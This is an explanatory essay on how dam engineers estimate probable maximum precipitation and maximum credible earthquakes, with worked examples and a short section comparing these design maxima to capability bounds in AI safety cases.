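# Maximum credible events in dam and earthquake engineering, and whether AI capabilities can be bounded in the same way

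## What is a maximum credible event, and why are dams designed for one?

A maximum credible event is the largest event of a given kind, such as a storm, a flood or an earthquake, that engineers judge reasonably possible at a site. They use it as a design load, so a large dam above a town must withstand it without losing its reservoir. Dam engineers in many countries do this, and so have designers of nuclear power plants in the United States.

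Engineers follow this practice because they lack data. Rainfall records cover between ten and a hundred years, but the storms that a big dam has to survive have return intervals of roughly 10,000 to 10 million years, according to the National Academies' review of American practice, *Modernizing Probable Maximum Precipitation Estimation* (2024). Even to estimate a 10,000-year storm from a century of measurements, they would have to extend the fitted curve to a span a hundred times as long as the record.

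A spillway carries surplus water past a dam, mainly to keep the dam from failing. *Extreme Floods and Earthquakes*, a chapter of the National Academies' 1985 report on dam safety, explains that a flood-control dam usually cannot stop every conceivable flood. In an extreme flood the reservoir fills, the spillway passes the excess downstream, and the damage there may be almost as bad as it would have been without the dam. About 82 percent of the dams that American regulators class as "high-hazard" are earth embankments, which are particularly prone to fail when water runs over the top. (A dam is high-hazard if its failure would probably kill people, regardless of its condition.) A failed dam adds its reservoir to the flood, and the resulting peak flow can far exceed that of any natural flood, according to the Federal Emergency Management Agency's *Selecting and Accommodating Inflow Design Floods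 for Dams* (2013).

### Return periods, floods and earthquakes

Engineers express rarity as an annual exceedance probability (AEP) or a return period. The AEP is the chance that rain, river flow or shaking will exceed a given level in any one year. The return period is its reciprocal, so an AEP of 1 in 10,000 corresponds to a return period of 10,000 years. The US Geological Survey stresses that this is an average interval, so two 10,000-year floods can come close together. If a dam operates for 100 years, the chance of at least one 10,000-year event in that time is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^100, or about 1 percent. The standard for ordinary buildings is much milder. Building codes typically use an earthquake with a return period of 475 years, which has a 10 percent chance of occurring within 50 years, according to a 2010 position paper in the trade magazine International Water Power & Dam Construction.

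For rain, the design load is the probable maximum precipitation (PMP), traditionally defined as the greatest depth of precipitation physically possible for a given duration, storm area, location and time of year. A site therefore has many PMP values. Thunderstorms usually set the value for a few hours over a small catchment, and broad, slower storms set it for several days over a large one. Engineers calculate the probable maximum flood (PMF) by running the PMP through a model of the river basin, with assumptions about how wet the ground already is and how fast the water runs off. The 1985 committee thought these steps involved enough judgment that qualified people working separately would not arrive at the same PMF.

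The equivalent for earthquakes is the maximum credible earthquake (MCE). The International Commission on Large Dams (ICOLD) defines it in *Selecting Seismic Parameters for Large Dams* (2010) as the largest magnitude reasonably conceivable on a recognized fault or within a tectonic province, given what geologists currently know or presume about the region. Magnitude describes the earthquake at its source, but a dam responds to the shaking that reaches its foundations, so engineers also use a safety evaluation earthquake (SEE). This is the level of shaking that a dam must withstand without an uncontrolled release of water, even if it is badly damaged. Where failure would be a disaster, designers normally set the SEE at the shaking that the MCE would produce, or at shaking with a very long return period, such as 10,000 years.

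PMP and MCE are probably not equally rare. In *Proposed Earthquake Criteria*, another chapter of the National Academies' 1985 report, the committee thought that a typical MCE might recur every 500 to 1,000 years or more, and put PMP at 10,000 to 1 million years. It did not consider this inconsistent, since both are meant to be maxima. That reasoning holds if the maximum is a true upper limit, because a fault could reach its limit every thousand years and never exceed it. If the "maximum" is only a large value, designing for the more frequent event gives less protection. ICOLD holds that engineers generally cannot determine the return period of MCE shaking.

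### From the Ohio flood to a national standard

The flood half of this vocabulary goes back to the 1913 flood in Ohio's Miami Valley. Over four days from March 23, roughly ten inches of rain fell on ground already soaked by melting snow and ice. More than 360 people died in the valley (Nemo, 2023, *Flood protection system tamed Ohio's Miami River*), and the wider flood killed more than 600 across Ohio, Indiana and other states. The Miami Conservancy District's *The History of MCD* lists nine earlier floods between 1805 and 1898 in Dayton, the valley's largest city, but none was comparable to the 1913 flood. Flood defenses designed in 1912 from that record would have been far too small.

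Before 1900, American dam designers often had little evidence beyond high-water marks, and some doubled the largest known flood. They tended to assume that each stream had already had its largest possible flood, according to the history chapter of the National Academies' 1985 report *Safety of Dams*.

After the 1913 flood, Dayton hired the drainage engineer Arthur Morgan. His organization, the Miami Conservancy District, compiled a catalog of extreme storms from around the United States and worked out what flooding they would have caused in the Miami Valley. This method, called storm transposition, treats a storm recorded in one place as if it could have happened in another. Morgan chose to design for a flow 40 percent above that of 1913, according to *Arthur Morgan Ushers in the Era of Engineered Flood Control*. Between 1918 and 1922, the District built five "dry dams", which hold water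 only during floods. They have held back floodwater more than 2,000 times since. Their first major test came in January 1937, when as much rain fell as in 1913 but over twelve days, which put less load on the dams than Morgan had planned for.

Federal dam building in the 1930s made the local method national. The US Army Corps of Engineers adopted the District's storm catalog, and in 1937 the Weather Bureau set up a section to determine the limiting rates of rainfall. Its meteorologists added moisture maximization, which scales a recorded storm up to the most moisture the air could have held. Around 1930 engineers had begun to use a statistical alternative, applying formal frequency analysis to river records. But later floods far exceeded anything such an analysis could have predicted from the earlier data, and most American hydrologists lost interest in using it as a guide to very rare floods.

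The new approach required that a maximum exist, and Robert Horton, a leading hydrologist of the era, argued that it did. He wrote that a small stream could no more produce a great Mississippi flood than "an ordinary barnyard fowl" could lay an egg three feet across. The U.S. Weather Bureau's *Generalized Estimates of Probable Maximum Precipitation for the United States* (1960) quoted the remark and applied the same reasoning to rain. This is a good argument against absurdly large values, but it doesn't help a spillway designer choose between, say, 25 and 35 inches.

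### "Maximum possible" becomes "probable maximum"

Early hydrometeorologists defined the maximum storm with few qualifications. In 1939 the Weather Bureau described its aim as finding a storm that no combination of meteorological factors could exceed. In 1947, in its first estimates for the whole eastern United States, it defined "maximum possible precipitation" as a depth that rain could reach but not exceed. It added that the figures were estimates because nobody fully knew the laws that limit rainfall. According to the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the name changed to "probable maximum precipitation" in about 1950. The Weather Bureau first used the new term in a report in 1956, where it called the two terms synonymous.

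The Bureau replaced "possible" with "probable" because "maximum possible" implied firmer knowledge of a physical limit than anyone had. But it explained in its 1960 paper, in a passage that the National Academies reprinted in 2024, that it had made the switch "with no intention or implication of making the values any different". The word "probable" is also misleading, because nobody had calculated a probability. Later definitions returned to the stronger claim. The American definition of 1982, still the most widely used, is again based on the greatest depth that is "physically possible".

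The WMO's 1973 manual gave two definitions of probable maximum precipitation. The conceptual definition is the physical limit, and the operational definition is the estimate that hydrometeorologists reach by following their procedure and give to engineers. The manual acknowledged that people might have "philosophical objections to the concept", but said that competent meteorologists and engineers had examined the resulting estimates and judged them adequate for design. The 1986 edition went further and claimed there was "virtually no risk" that a storm would exceed the estimates. The 2009 edition dropped the operational definition.

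By the conceptual definition, no storm can exceed the PMP, but a storm can exceed an operational estimate, which is then raised. Estimates have moved substantially in both directions. Those for the eastern United States rose by 10 to 30 percent between 1947 and 1978. A 2018 study of Colorado and New Mexico lowered the earlier federal values, with the largest average reduction, 62 percent, in one mountain region. Any physical limit on rainfall over the Rockies could hardly have fallen by more than half in thirty years, so the change came from the method and the data. The WMO acknowledged in 1973 that there was then no objective way to tell whether a given estimate was too high or too low.

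### Why engineers kept the maximum

Designing dams for a maximum credible event is usually defended as fair, even though the standard has no known probability and no error bars. People who live below a dam did not choose the risk, and the owner who would save money on a smaller spillway is often someone else, so the builders should, if they can, avoid adding to the danger those people already face.

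The main alternative to designing for a maximum event came from a committee of the American Society of Civil Engineers, which in 1973 proposed choosing the spillway with the lowest sum of construction cost and expected flood damage, counting each death at the amount courts then awarded. Few engineers adopted this method because they disliked putting a price on lives, the answer depended heavily on the interest rate, and the calculation needed the probabilities of very rare floods, which nobody had.

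The 1985 National Academies committee generally supported the PMF for new high-hazard dams but was uneasy about it. Many existing spillways fell short of the PMF and had survived, so the standard might be higher than necessary. Designers also had an incentive to oversize spillways, since hardly anyone complains about unused capacity, while a failure brings an inquiry. The committee also thought that official descriptions of the PMF as a flood with virtually no chance of being exceeded had helped to spread "a myth of absolute safety".

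Dams have seldom failed because a flood exceeded the design criteria; the National Academies called such failures "exceedingly rare" in 2024. This record is good evidence that the standard is cautious, but much weaker evidence that it marks a natural limit, because the record would look the same if the probable maximum precipitation (PMP) were just a very high level of rainfall that few dams had yet experienced. The 2024 committee took that view of PMP and recommended redefining it as a rainfall depth with an extremely low chance of being exceeded in any year.

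### Upper bounds, forecasts and AI

A maximum differs from a forecast, and ICOLD's guidelines contain an example of each. Besides the SEE, which is a maximum, they define an operating basis earthquake, the shaking after which a dam should still work and need only easy repairs. ICOLD suggests a return period of at least 145 years for it. At 145 years, the strongest shaking in a century is as likely to be above that level as below it, so the level is a central estimate. Owners can accept those odds because stronger shaking would mostly cost them money. For the loss of the reservoir, they need an upper bound, a level that the load should not exceed at all. An upper bound would be a poor forecast, because the actual load nearly always falls far below it.

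AI developers face a similar choice between estimates. Before releasing a model, a company may want to show that it could not, for example, help a novice make a biological weapon. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. The part claiming that the system lacks the capability to cause a given harm is called an inability argument. It needs a capability bound, which is a level of ability that the system will not exceed under stated conditions, such as a given set of tools and amount of computing time. A central forecast cannot serve as this bound, because the model would turn out more capable than forecast about half the time.

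A test score alone gives only a lower bound on what a model can do. Scores depend on elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools, extra training and computing time that testers use to draw out a model's abilities, and somebody with better methods may later get more out of the same model. Rain gauge records have the same limitation, because the biggest storm recorded is only a lower bound on the biggest storm possible.

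Dam engineers try to get from a lower bound to an upper bound by arguing that an effect can't exceed a certain size because something it depends on is physically limited. For example, air can hold only so much moisture, and a fault has only so much length to break. The questions are what, if anything, could similarly bound an AI system's capabilities, and whether the physical arguments have worked as well for dams as their users hoped. Nobody appears to have published a detailed comparison of the two cases, so the evidence has to come from two literatures that developed separately.

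## How is the largest possible rainfall at a dam calculated?

Meteorologists estimate probable maximum precipitation (PMP) with storm transposition and moisture maximization, the techniques that Arthur Morgan's engineers and the Weather Bureau introduced, and then adjust the results for terrain and for gaps in the data. Engineers call this the storm-based method, and its basic equation has not changed since the 1940s, according to the National Academies. (Some engineers instead use a statistical method devised by David Hershfield, which works from the average and spread of each year's heaviest rainfall.)

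The storm-based method mixes physics, statistics and judgment:

| Step | What analysts do | What the step mainly rests on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Storm catalog | Collect extreme storms and map their rainfall | Measurement, with many gaps |
| Transposition | Decide where else each storm could have happened | Judgment |
| Moisture maximization | Multiply the rain by the ratio of maximum moisture to the storm's own moisture | Physics for the ratio, statistics for the maximum, judgment for the storm's moisture and for a cap on the ratio |
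| Terrain adjustment | Allow for mountains that block moisture or lift the air | Simplified physics for blocking, mostly statistics for lifting |
| Envelopment | Draw smooth curves over the largest adjusted values | Judgment |
| Conversion to a flood | Run the rain through a model of the river basin | Physics and calibration, with judgment about the timing of the rain |

### The rain equation

The physical part of the method begins with four ingredients of heavy rain. The meteorologist Charles Doswell and colleagues combined them in 1996 in an equation that the National Academies adopted for its review:

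P = E × w × q × D

- P is the depth of rain that falls at a point.
- E is the precipitation efficiency, roughly the share of the rising water vapor that reaches the ground as rain.
- w is the average speed at which moist air rises.
- q is the moisture in the air entering the bottom of the updraft.
- D is how long the rain lasts.

An engineer who knew the largest possible value of each ingredient could multiply them together to get the largest possible rainfall. The engineer chooses the duration, such as six hours for a six-hour PMP. Weather stations have measured moisture for a long time. Efficiency is harder to observe, but it approaches 1 in the heaviest rainstorms and can briefly exceed 1 when winds sweep in raindrops from the sides. The main obstacle is the updraft speed, w, which nobody had usefully measured in the 1940s and which is still very difficult to measure in intense storms.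 In 1967 the hydrometeorologist Vance Myers called the inflow of air that feeds an updraft "notoriously elusive".

The Weather Bureau's solution was to use the rain itself as a measure of everything else. If a storm dropped a depth P_obs from air with moisture q_obs, then the product of the other three ingredients must have been:

E × w × D = P_obs / q_obs

Suppose that this storm was about as efficient and vigorous as a storm can be. Suppose also that it would have stayed exactly as vigorous in moister air. The greatest possible rain is then the same product multiplied by the greatest possible moisture, q_max:

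PMP = P_obs × q_max / q_obs

Engineers can now calculate a maximum without knowing the efficiency or the updraft speed. But they have estimated an upper limit only for the moisture. For the strength of the storm, they have used the most extreme value on record, so the result depends heavily on which storms they choose.

### The storm catalog and the Smethport storm

The main American catalog, kept by the Army Corps of Engineers, covers more than 550 storms from 1875 to 1969, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The commission described the whole procedure in a 2021 guide after reviewing new rainfall estimates for nuclear plants. For each storm, analysts tabulate the greatest average depth of rain over areas of different sizes and for different durations. They need values for different areas because a storm's average depth falls quickly as the area grows.

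Ordinary rain gauges seldom catch the center of an extreme storm. The U.S. Weather Bureau noted that it had only about one regular station per 275 square miles, so heavier rain than any in its tables had probably fallen between stations. Investigators therefore made "bucket surveys" after big storms. They looked for troughs, milk cans and other containers left outdoors, and calculated the depth of rain from the volume of water and the width of the opening.

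The most important of these surveys followed a storm on July 17–18, 1942, in north-central Pennsylvania, which engineers named after the town of Smethport. The floods killed 15 people. *Notable Local Floods of 1942-43* (Erskine and Eisenlohr, 1952) describes how the survey began. The regular stations had recorded at most a little over 8 inches of rain. James Stewart, an engineer at the West Penn Power Company, doubted that 8 inches after a drought could have done so much damage, and he was worried about the spillways of his company's dams. In August he went to the area and began asking farmers what they had left outside during the storm.

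At about 7:45 on the morning of July 18, someone on a farm near Port Allegany set out a glass jar. It collected 30.8 inches (about 780 mm) of rain in four and a half hours and overflowed. The National Academies still listed this in 2024 as a world record for that duration. Eisenlohr estimated that at least 35 inches fell there during the whole storm, allowing for the overflow and the rain that fell before the jar was set out. The highest 24-hour total from any regular Pennsylvania station in the U.S. Weather Bureau's tables was 10.42 inches.

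Good evidence supported the record from the overflowing jar. The Corps of Engineers and the power company visited farms throughout the area and brought the total to nearly 500 rainfall records. The surveyors estimated more than 30 inches of rain at two other places. On the farm with the jar, the only drainage channel before the storm was a worn strip of meadow about a foot wide. The runoff cut a new channel about 5 feet deep and more than 10 feet across.

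The investigators were less sure how much rain had fallen over the whole region. The Corps thought the Weather Bureau's map showed too much rain for the flooding that followed, and drew another with smaller amounts. Erskine and Eisenlohr published a further version that used the smaller amounts wherever they were consistent with the data. It gave an average depth of 35.8 inches over the wettest square mile, 22.6 inches over 100 square miles and 13.5 inches over 1,000.

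The catalog's bigger weakness is that it is missing storms. Investigators usually surveyed a storm because it had killed people or destroyed railroad tracks, so storms over empty country were less likely to be surveyed. Funding for surveys also shrank after the federal government finished its large dams in the early 1980s. According to the National Academies, records of extreme river floods imply that many storms of PMP size are missing. Because the catalog is not a regular sample of storms, statisticians can't use it in the normal way to put error bars on a PMP estimate.

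### Moving a storm to the dam

Few catchments have had a storm of this kind in the period of record, so analysts use storms recorded elsewhere, a method called transposition. They reason that a storm that struck one valley could as easily have struck another with a similar climate. If ten such valleys each have a century of records, and their worst storms occur independently, an engineer has the equivalent of about a thousand years of records. The National Academies calls this "trading space for time".

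Moving a storm to another place works only if the two places are alike. Under the usual rules listed by the NRC, analysts should not move a storm across a major mountain range, by more than 5 or 6 degrees of latitude, or unreasonably far from its source of moisture. They often also avoid changing its elevation by more than about 1,000 feet. But these are rules of thumb, and meteorologists use their judgment in each case.

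They have done so since the method began. When Arthur Morgan's engineers planned the flood defenses of the Miami Valley in Ohio, they had to decide whether to include a July 1916 storm that hit the eastern edge of the Blue Ridge Mountains in North Carolina. It was much larger than anything else in their catalog. They left it out because, Morgan wrote, "such storms cannot cross the mountain barrier".

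Federal meteorologists reasoned similarly about Smethport. Their estimates for the eastern United States assume that storm could occur anywhere in a region stretching about 1,000 miles from northern Alabama to central New York, with its eastern edge close to the western crest of the Appalachians. The National Academies found the boundary plausible but said nobody had presented compelling scientific arguments for it. The region's southern end is nearly 7 degrees of latitude from Port Allegany, which is farther than the rule of thumb allows.

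Over large parts of the eastern United States, PMP for durations of less than a day depends strongly on whether the Smethport storm is assumed to be possible there. Several recent state studies have produced values 20 to 60 percent below the federal ones, and the National Academies attributed this largely to tighter limits on where a few crucial storms, especially Smethport, could have happened. The NRC sensibly suggests testing whether a storm catalog is large enough by checking that removing any one storm doesn't change the estimate much. By that test, the catalog is too small for much of the East.

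Stricter limits are not always more accurate, though. They make an engineer less likely to design for a storm that could never reach the site, but they also leave fewer storms to choose from, so the largest is more likely to be smaller than the worst storm the site could get. The NRC recommends looser limits where local records are sparse.

### Scaling up the moisture

For the next step, analysts need to know how much moisture the storm had and how much it could have had. They express both as precipitable water, the depth of liquid that would form if all the vapor in a column of air condensed. Weather balloons did not routinely measure the upper air during most of the older storms, so analysts start from the ground-level dew point, the temperature at which air becomes saturated. They assume that the whole column is saturated and look up its water content in a table. For example, a dew point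 of 71°F corresponds to 2.36 inches (60 mm) of precipitable water above sea level.

This step has the firmest physics behind it, because the amount of vapor that air can hold at a given temperature is well established. In an example for a planned dam in Alaska, the Alaska Energy Authority (2014) used the temperature of the sea surface, as analysts do when a storm's moisture comes from the ocean. The storm drew on water at 75°F, equivalent to 2.85 inches of moisture, and the maximum was 79°F, equivalent to 3.44 inches. The storm's rainfall is therefore multiplied by 3.44/2.85, or 1.21.

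The inputs are much less certain than the table. The moist air that fed a storm may have come from hundreds of miles away, and the analyst has to decide which weather stations it passed over and when. In one case the NRC found that a consultant had used a dew point from air that would have arrived after most of the rain had fallen. A 1°F error in the dew point changes the PMP by about 4 to 5 percent.

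Older storms pose another problem because observers read the dew point only two or three times a day. Consultants comparing these readings with modern hourly averages had been adding 7°F for thunderstorm clusters. Scientists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory checked a set of Midwestern storms for the NRC and found that 3 or 4°F was more reasonable. A higher dew point for the storm leaves less room to scale it up, so at 4 to 5 percent per degree, this correction alone could lower a PMP estimate by 12 to 20 percent.

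Analysts then need the "maximum" moisture. Older federal studies used the highest dew points on record for the place and time of year. Recent studies use the 100-year dew point, which has a 1 percent chance of being exceeded in any year. The chance that it is exceeded at least once in a century is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 percent. For moisture from the sea, analysts use a sea surface temperature two standard deviations above average, which has a return period of about 40 years. The National Academies called the choice between these two levels inconsistent and arbitrary. Neither level is a physical limit, and actual conditions will probably exceed the chosen value within the life of the dam, even though moisture is the only ingredient the method maximizes separately.

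Analysts also cap the ratio at 1.5. If a storm formed in such dry air that the formula would increase its rain by 70 percent, they increase it by only 50 percent. Federal meteorologists introduced the cap to avoid unreasonable results, but neither the NRC nor the National Academies could find a clear justification for that particular number. The NRC suggests having some cap because a storm with far more moisture might behave quite differently. That is sensible, but it implies that rain does not stay proportional to moisture indefinitely.

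### A worked example

Suppose that a storm dropped 500 mm of rain from air holding 60 mm of precipitable water. (A storm can drop far more water than the air above it holds at any moment, because winds keep bringing in more. Here they must have replaced the moisture more than eight times.) If the air at that place and season could have held 75 mm, the moisture factor is 75/60, or 1.25, and the maximized rainfall is:

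500 × 75/60 = 625 mm

Now suppose that the dam is farther north, where the most the air could hold is 66 mm. To move the storm there, the analyst multiplies by the ratio of the two maximums:

625 × 66/75 = 550 mm

The 75 mm cancels out, so the full calculation reduces to 500 × 66/60. The 75 mm would affect the result only if the first factor had reached the cap.

The 550 mm is one candidate for the PMP at the dam. The analyst repeats the calculation for every storm that could have happened there, and the largest result normally determines the estimate. The other storms in the catalog may then have little or no effect on it.

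### Mountains, smooth curves and the flood

The example assumes similar terrain at both places. If a ridge stands between the dam and the source of moisture, analysts subtract the moisture below the ridge's average height. This is a crude picture of how wind crosses a range, because it treats the air as still layers and assumes the mountain blocks the lowest ones. The method also ignores any ridge that the original storm had already crossed, so analysts may reduce the rain for a barrier near the dam without adding back what a barrier removed where the storm occurred.

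Mountains can also increase rainfall by forcing air upward. To account for this, federal meteorologists estimated how much of a storm's rain would have fallen without the mountains, then added an allowance for the slopes at the dam. The procedure was so complicated that others had trouble reproducing it. Consultants have recently used a simpler method, the ratio of the 100-year rainfall at the dam to the 100-year rainfall where the storm happened. This works only if the rarest storms follow the same geographical pattern as 100-year storms. They apparently don't in the upper Ohio Valley, where the National Academies pointed out that 100-year rainfall over periods of less than a day is lower than in the surrounding areas, while PMP is higher.

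Consultants usually capped this terrain ratio at 1.5 too, but they set no lower limit, so nothing restricted how far terrain could reduce an estimate. The NRC recommended a minimum of 0.67, which is 1/1.5.

After making these adjustments, analysts plot the largest rainfall values against duration and storm area, and draw smooth curves that pass over the top of them. This step, called envelopment, keeps the estimate for a particular duration from being too low because no recorded storm was extreme at that duration. Analysts also smooth the results across the map. The National Academies found that envelopment had little grounding in storm physics or statistics, but still recommended it for now because there are so few recorded storms. Several recent state studies left envelopment out. Their estimates are generally lower, and can jump sharply between neighboring places on either side of a line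 that an analyst has drawn.

To convert the PMP into a probable maximum flood (PMF), hydrologists first have to choose how the rain is distributed across the basin and from hour to hour, and calibrate the runoff model. *Probable Maximum Precipitation Flooding Analysis for Nuclear Power Plant Permitting* describes these steps for reactor sites. The timing of the rain can matter as much as the total. The most intense hour may set the highest water level in the drainage around a building, while a large river responds more to the total over several days. A large change in rainfall also doesn't always produce a large change in the flood level. After the 2011 Fukushima accident, the owners of 61 American nuclear sites recalculated their flood hazards, and 26 of them used new site-specific rainfall estimates. For many of these sites, the NRC found that replacing the federal rainfall values changed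 the water level by less than 6 inches.

### The two assumptions behind the method

Better data could reduce many of these problems, but even with perfect measurements, the formula would give a maximum only if two assumptions hold. The first is that a storm's strength is independent of its moisture, so engineers can increase q without changing E × w × D. The second is that at least one storm in the catalog was already close to the greatest strength possible in the region. Myers set out this reasoning in 1967.

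Considerable evidence suggests that w and q are not independent. When water vapor condenses, it releases heat, which makes the surrounding air more buoyant and can strengthen the updraft, so a larger q can also increase w. In the 1947 storm at Holt, Missouri, which dropped 305 mm of rain in 42 minutes, surges in the storm's strength coincided with increases in the moisture flowing into it. Computer simulations of intense storms also typically find that rainfall does not change in proportion to moisture. The air's capacity for vapor rises by about 7 percent per degree Celsius, but modeling studies have found that extreme hourly rainfall rises by 10 to 14 percent. The National Academies concluded that research contradicts the assumption of independence, and that one-hour extremes seem to increase 1.5 to 2 times as fast as moisture.

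In the worked example, the air at the original site could have held 25 percent more moisture than the storm had. If rain increases 1.5 to 2 times as fast, it goes up by 37.5 to 50 percent, and the 625 mm becomes about 690 to 750 mm. At the dam, where the moisture could be only 10 percent higher than in the storm, the correction is smaller:

| Site | Extra moisture | Rain rises as fast as moisture | 1.5 times as fast | Twice as fast |
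| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Where the storm happened | 25% | 625 mm | 688 mm | 750 mm |
| At the dam | 10% | 550 mm | 575 mm | 600 mm |

These figures apply to rain over about an hour. For storms lasting a day or more, the National Academies thought the proportional rule might be roughly right. So the error is probably largest for small catchments, where short thunderstorms set the PMP and many high-hazard dams are located.

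However, extra moisture does not always produce more rain at a given spot. Some thunderstorms drop the most rain when the edge of the cold air beneath them stays still, so that new cells keep forming over the same place. The edge stays still only with the right amount of evaporation and melting, and slightly different moisture could set it moving and spread the rain out. The National Academies also noted that the method might need only a weaker kind of independence, in which the strongest storms, as a group, do not tend to occur in especially moist air. But the faster increase in hourly rainfall is evidence against this weaker assumption too.

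The assumption about near-maximum strength is harder to test. To check whether the Smethport storm was close to the limit, an engineer would need to know the limit, which is what the method was invented to estimate. A larger catalog makes the assumption more plausible, as does transposition, which lets each site draw on more storms. Storms missing from the catalog make it less plausible. The NRC adds that the assumption may fail in a changing climate, because the strongest storms now possible may not have occurred in the past.

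Weather models could eventually replace some of this reasoning. Tarouilly and Tomlinson (2025) explain in *Probable Maximum Precipitation (PMP)* that newer approaches keep the logic of the storm-based method but calculate the rain from the equations of atmospheric physics. A model can simulate how the updraft responds to extra moisture, so the engineer no longer has to assume that the two are independent. But a modeler who starts from a historical storm still has to choose the storm. The National Academies recommended simulating the great historical storms, and named Smethport as one of the challenging cases. Researchers have reproduced some large, mountain-driven storms well, but short, local storms are especially difficult to simulate, and the independence assumption is weakest for them.

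### Maximization as a safety factor

An engineer could accept all these criticisms and still defend moisture maximization as a safety factor, like the extra strength a bridge designer adds in case the steel is weaker or the traffic heavier than expected. The method would then not have to describe what a real storm would do. The 625 mm in the example may not be a true maximum, but it is 25 percent more than the storm dropped, and that storm was among the worst on record.

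American rules require nuclear plants to withstand the most severe natural events in the historical record, with enough margin "for the limited accuracy, quantity, and period of time" of the data. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission treats the probable maximum flood as a conservative design criterion that satisfies this rule, though it acknowledges that estimates of probable maximum precipitation are typically below the theoretical upper limit.

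This is a better defense than the claim that no storm can exceed the estimate, but moisture maximization is an odd safety factor. Engineers normally add more margin where they are less certain, but this margin depends on how humid the air was on the day of the storm. They may add 50 percent to the rainfall from a storm that formed in dry air and almost nothing to the rainfall from one that formed in air already near the maximum humidity, even though they know no more about how much stronger the second storm's updraft could have been. They also can't work out how much margin would be enough, because the National Academies saw no way to produce statistically sound uncertainty estimates for the storm-based method.

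## How is the largest credible earthquake at a dam calculated?

Engineers usually estimate the maximum credible earthquake (MCE) and its effects in four steps. They find the faults near the dam, decide on the largest rupture each fault could have, convert the size of that rupture to a magnitude, and estimate how hard the ground at the dam would shake. They call this method deterministic because it starts from one chosen earthquake and ignores how often such an earthquake happens. (A probabilistic analysis instead adds up the effects of all possible earthquakes, weighted by how often each one occurs.)

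Earthquake engineers have an advantage over meteorologists because faults stay in place and geologists can date their movements thousands of years later, whereas a storm is gone within days. Strain builds up in the earth's crust until the rock fails, nearly always along an existing fault, because the rock is weaker there. The National Academies' *Design Earthquake Estimates*, a chapter of the 1985 report on dam safety, explains that scientists could in principle predict earthquakes if they knew the shape of each fault, the stress on it and the stress at which it would slip. Nobody has enough of these data, so engineers rely on what they can measure, mainly the size of the fault.

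### Finding the faults

Geologists study the area within at least 100 km of the dam, and up to 300 km if there is a major fault farther away. They map the faults, dig trenches across them to date past movements, and search old newspapers and other records for earthquakes from before there were seismographs.

They then decide which faults are active. ICOLD counts a fault as active if it has moved in the last 11,000 years. It also counts large faults that moved between 11,000 and 35,000 years ago, and major faults that have moved repeatedly in the last 1.8 million years. These limits mostly follow the boundaries of geological periods, and passing one does not make a fault safe. Fraser (2001), describing the practice of California's dam safety agency, notes that no single definition of an active fault is universally accepted. Whether a fault is classed as active matters because engineers in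 California drop it from the calculation completely once they judge it inactive.

Some regions have no mapped faults to judge. In most earthquakes east of the Rocky Mountains, the rupture never reaches the surface, so geologists can't measure it in the field. Engineers there divide the country into "seismotectonic provinces", areas with similar geology and earthquake history, and choose an MCE for each province. They usually make it larger than any earthquake on record, because the record is much shorter than the time between the largest earthquakes.

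This resembles storm transposition, because an earthquake recorded in one part of a province could have happened in any other part. But if the dam is inside the province, the same reasoning would put the MCE directly underneath it. The National Academies thought this would give unrealistically strong shaking, because an earthquake of that size is extremely unlikely to strike at exactly that spot. Engineers instead assume that it happens at a distance equal to a small fraction of the province's width. That is a reasonable way to design a dam, but it replaces the worst earthquake that could happen with one that engineers consider unlikely enough, even though nobody has calculated a probability.

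When engineers know the fault, they make the stricter assumption that the earthquake happens at the point on it closest to the dam. This overstates the shaking from most earthquakes on the fault, but one will probably happen at that point eventually.

### From rupture to magnitude

The size of an earthquake depends on how much of the fault breaks and how far the two sides slip past each other. Seismologists combine these in the seismic moment:

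M0 = μ × A × D

- M0 is the seismic moment, in newton-meters.
- μ is the stiffness of the rock, or more exactly its resistance to shearing. The usual value for the crust is 3 × 10^10 pascals.
- A is the area of the fault that breaks, which is its length times its width measured down the slope of the fault.
- D is the average slip over that area.

They then convert the moment to a magnitude:

Mw = (2/3) × (log10 M0 − 9.05)

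Because the scale is logarithmic, one whole step in magnitude corresponds to about 32 times the moment.

Suppose that a segment of a fault near a dam is 100 km long and can break to a depth of 15 km on a vertical surface. If it slips by 3 m on average, the moment is:

3 × 10^10 × (100,000 × 15,000) × 3 = 1.35 × 10^20 N·m

This gives a magnitude of about 7.4. Now suppose the rupture continues into the next segment, so that 200 km of the fault breaks. Longer ruptures tend to slip farther, so suppose the average slip is 5 m. The moment more than triples, to 4.5 × 10^20 N·m, and the magnitude rises to about 7.7.

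Geologists divide faults into segments at bends, gaps and other places where past ruptures seem to have stopped. Fraser explains that California's engineers estimate the maximum magnitude from this segmentation and from how far the fault has slipped in the past. An older rule of thumb, which the National Academies mentioned in 1985, was to assume that three-quarters of the fault's total length would break, which leaves out the possibility that the whole fault would break. The National Academies committee also said that engineers usually chose a maximum credible earthquake with some "reasonable" return period in mind, and didn't try to find one that would not be exceeded in 100 million years.

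### Regressions and their scatter

Engineers seldom know in advance how far a fault will slip, so they often estimate the magnitude from the length or area of the rupture alone, using formulas fitted to past earthquakes. Wells and Coppersmith (1994), in *New Empirical Relationships among Magnitude, Rupture Length, Rupture Width, Rupture Area*, published a widely used set. They compiled data on 421 earthquakes from around the world and kept the 244 with the most reliable measurements. For all types of fault together, they found:

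M = 5.08 + 1.16 × log10(length of the surface rupture in km)

M = 4.07 + 0.98 × log10(area of the rupture in km²)

The standard deviations are 0.28 magnitude units for length and 0.24 for area. The formulas give slightly different answers for the example:

| Rupture | From the moment | From length | From area |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One segment: 100 km by 15 km, 3 m of slip | 7.4 | 7.4 | 7.2 |
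| Two segments: 200 km by 15 km, 5 m of slip | 7.7 | 7.7 | 7.5 |

The area formula gives lower values partly because the example assumes a lot of slip. In Wells and Coppersmith's data, a 100 km surface rupture typically has an average slip of about 2.1 m, which would give a magnitude of 7.3. But slip in individual earthquakes often differs from the typical value by a factor of two or more.

The formulas also give different magnitudes for real earthquakes. The 1906 San Francisco earthquake had a magnitude of 7.9 and broke the surface along 432 km of the San Andreas Fault. The length formula gives 8.1 and the area formula 7.7. Putting the estimated area and average slip into the moment equation gives 7.8.

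These errors are fairly small for a formula with a single input, but they matter when estimating a maximum. A regression line gives the average magnitude for a rupture of a given length, so about half of all ruptures that long will have a larger magnitude. An engineer who enters the longest rupture a fault could have into the length formula therefore gets the average magnitude for ruptures of that length, not the maximum. For a 100 km rupture, one standard deviation above the average is about magnitude 7.7, the same as the average for a rupture twice as long.

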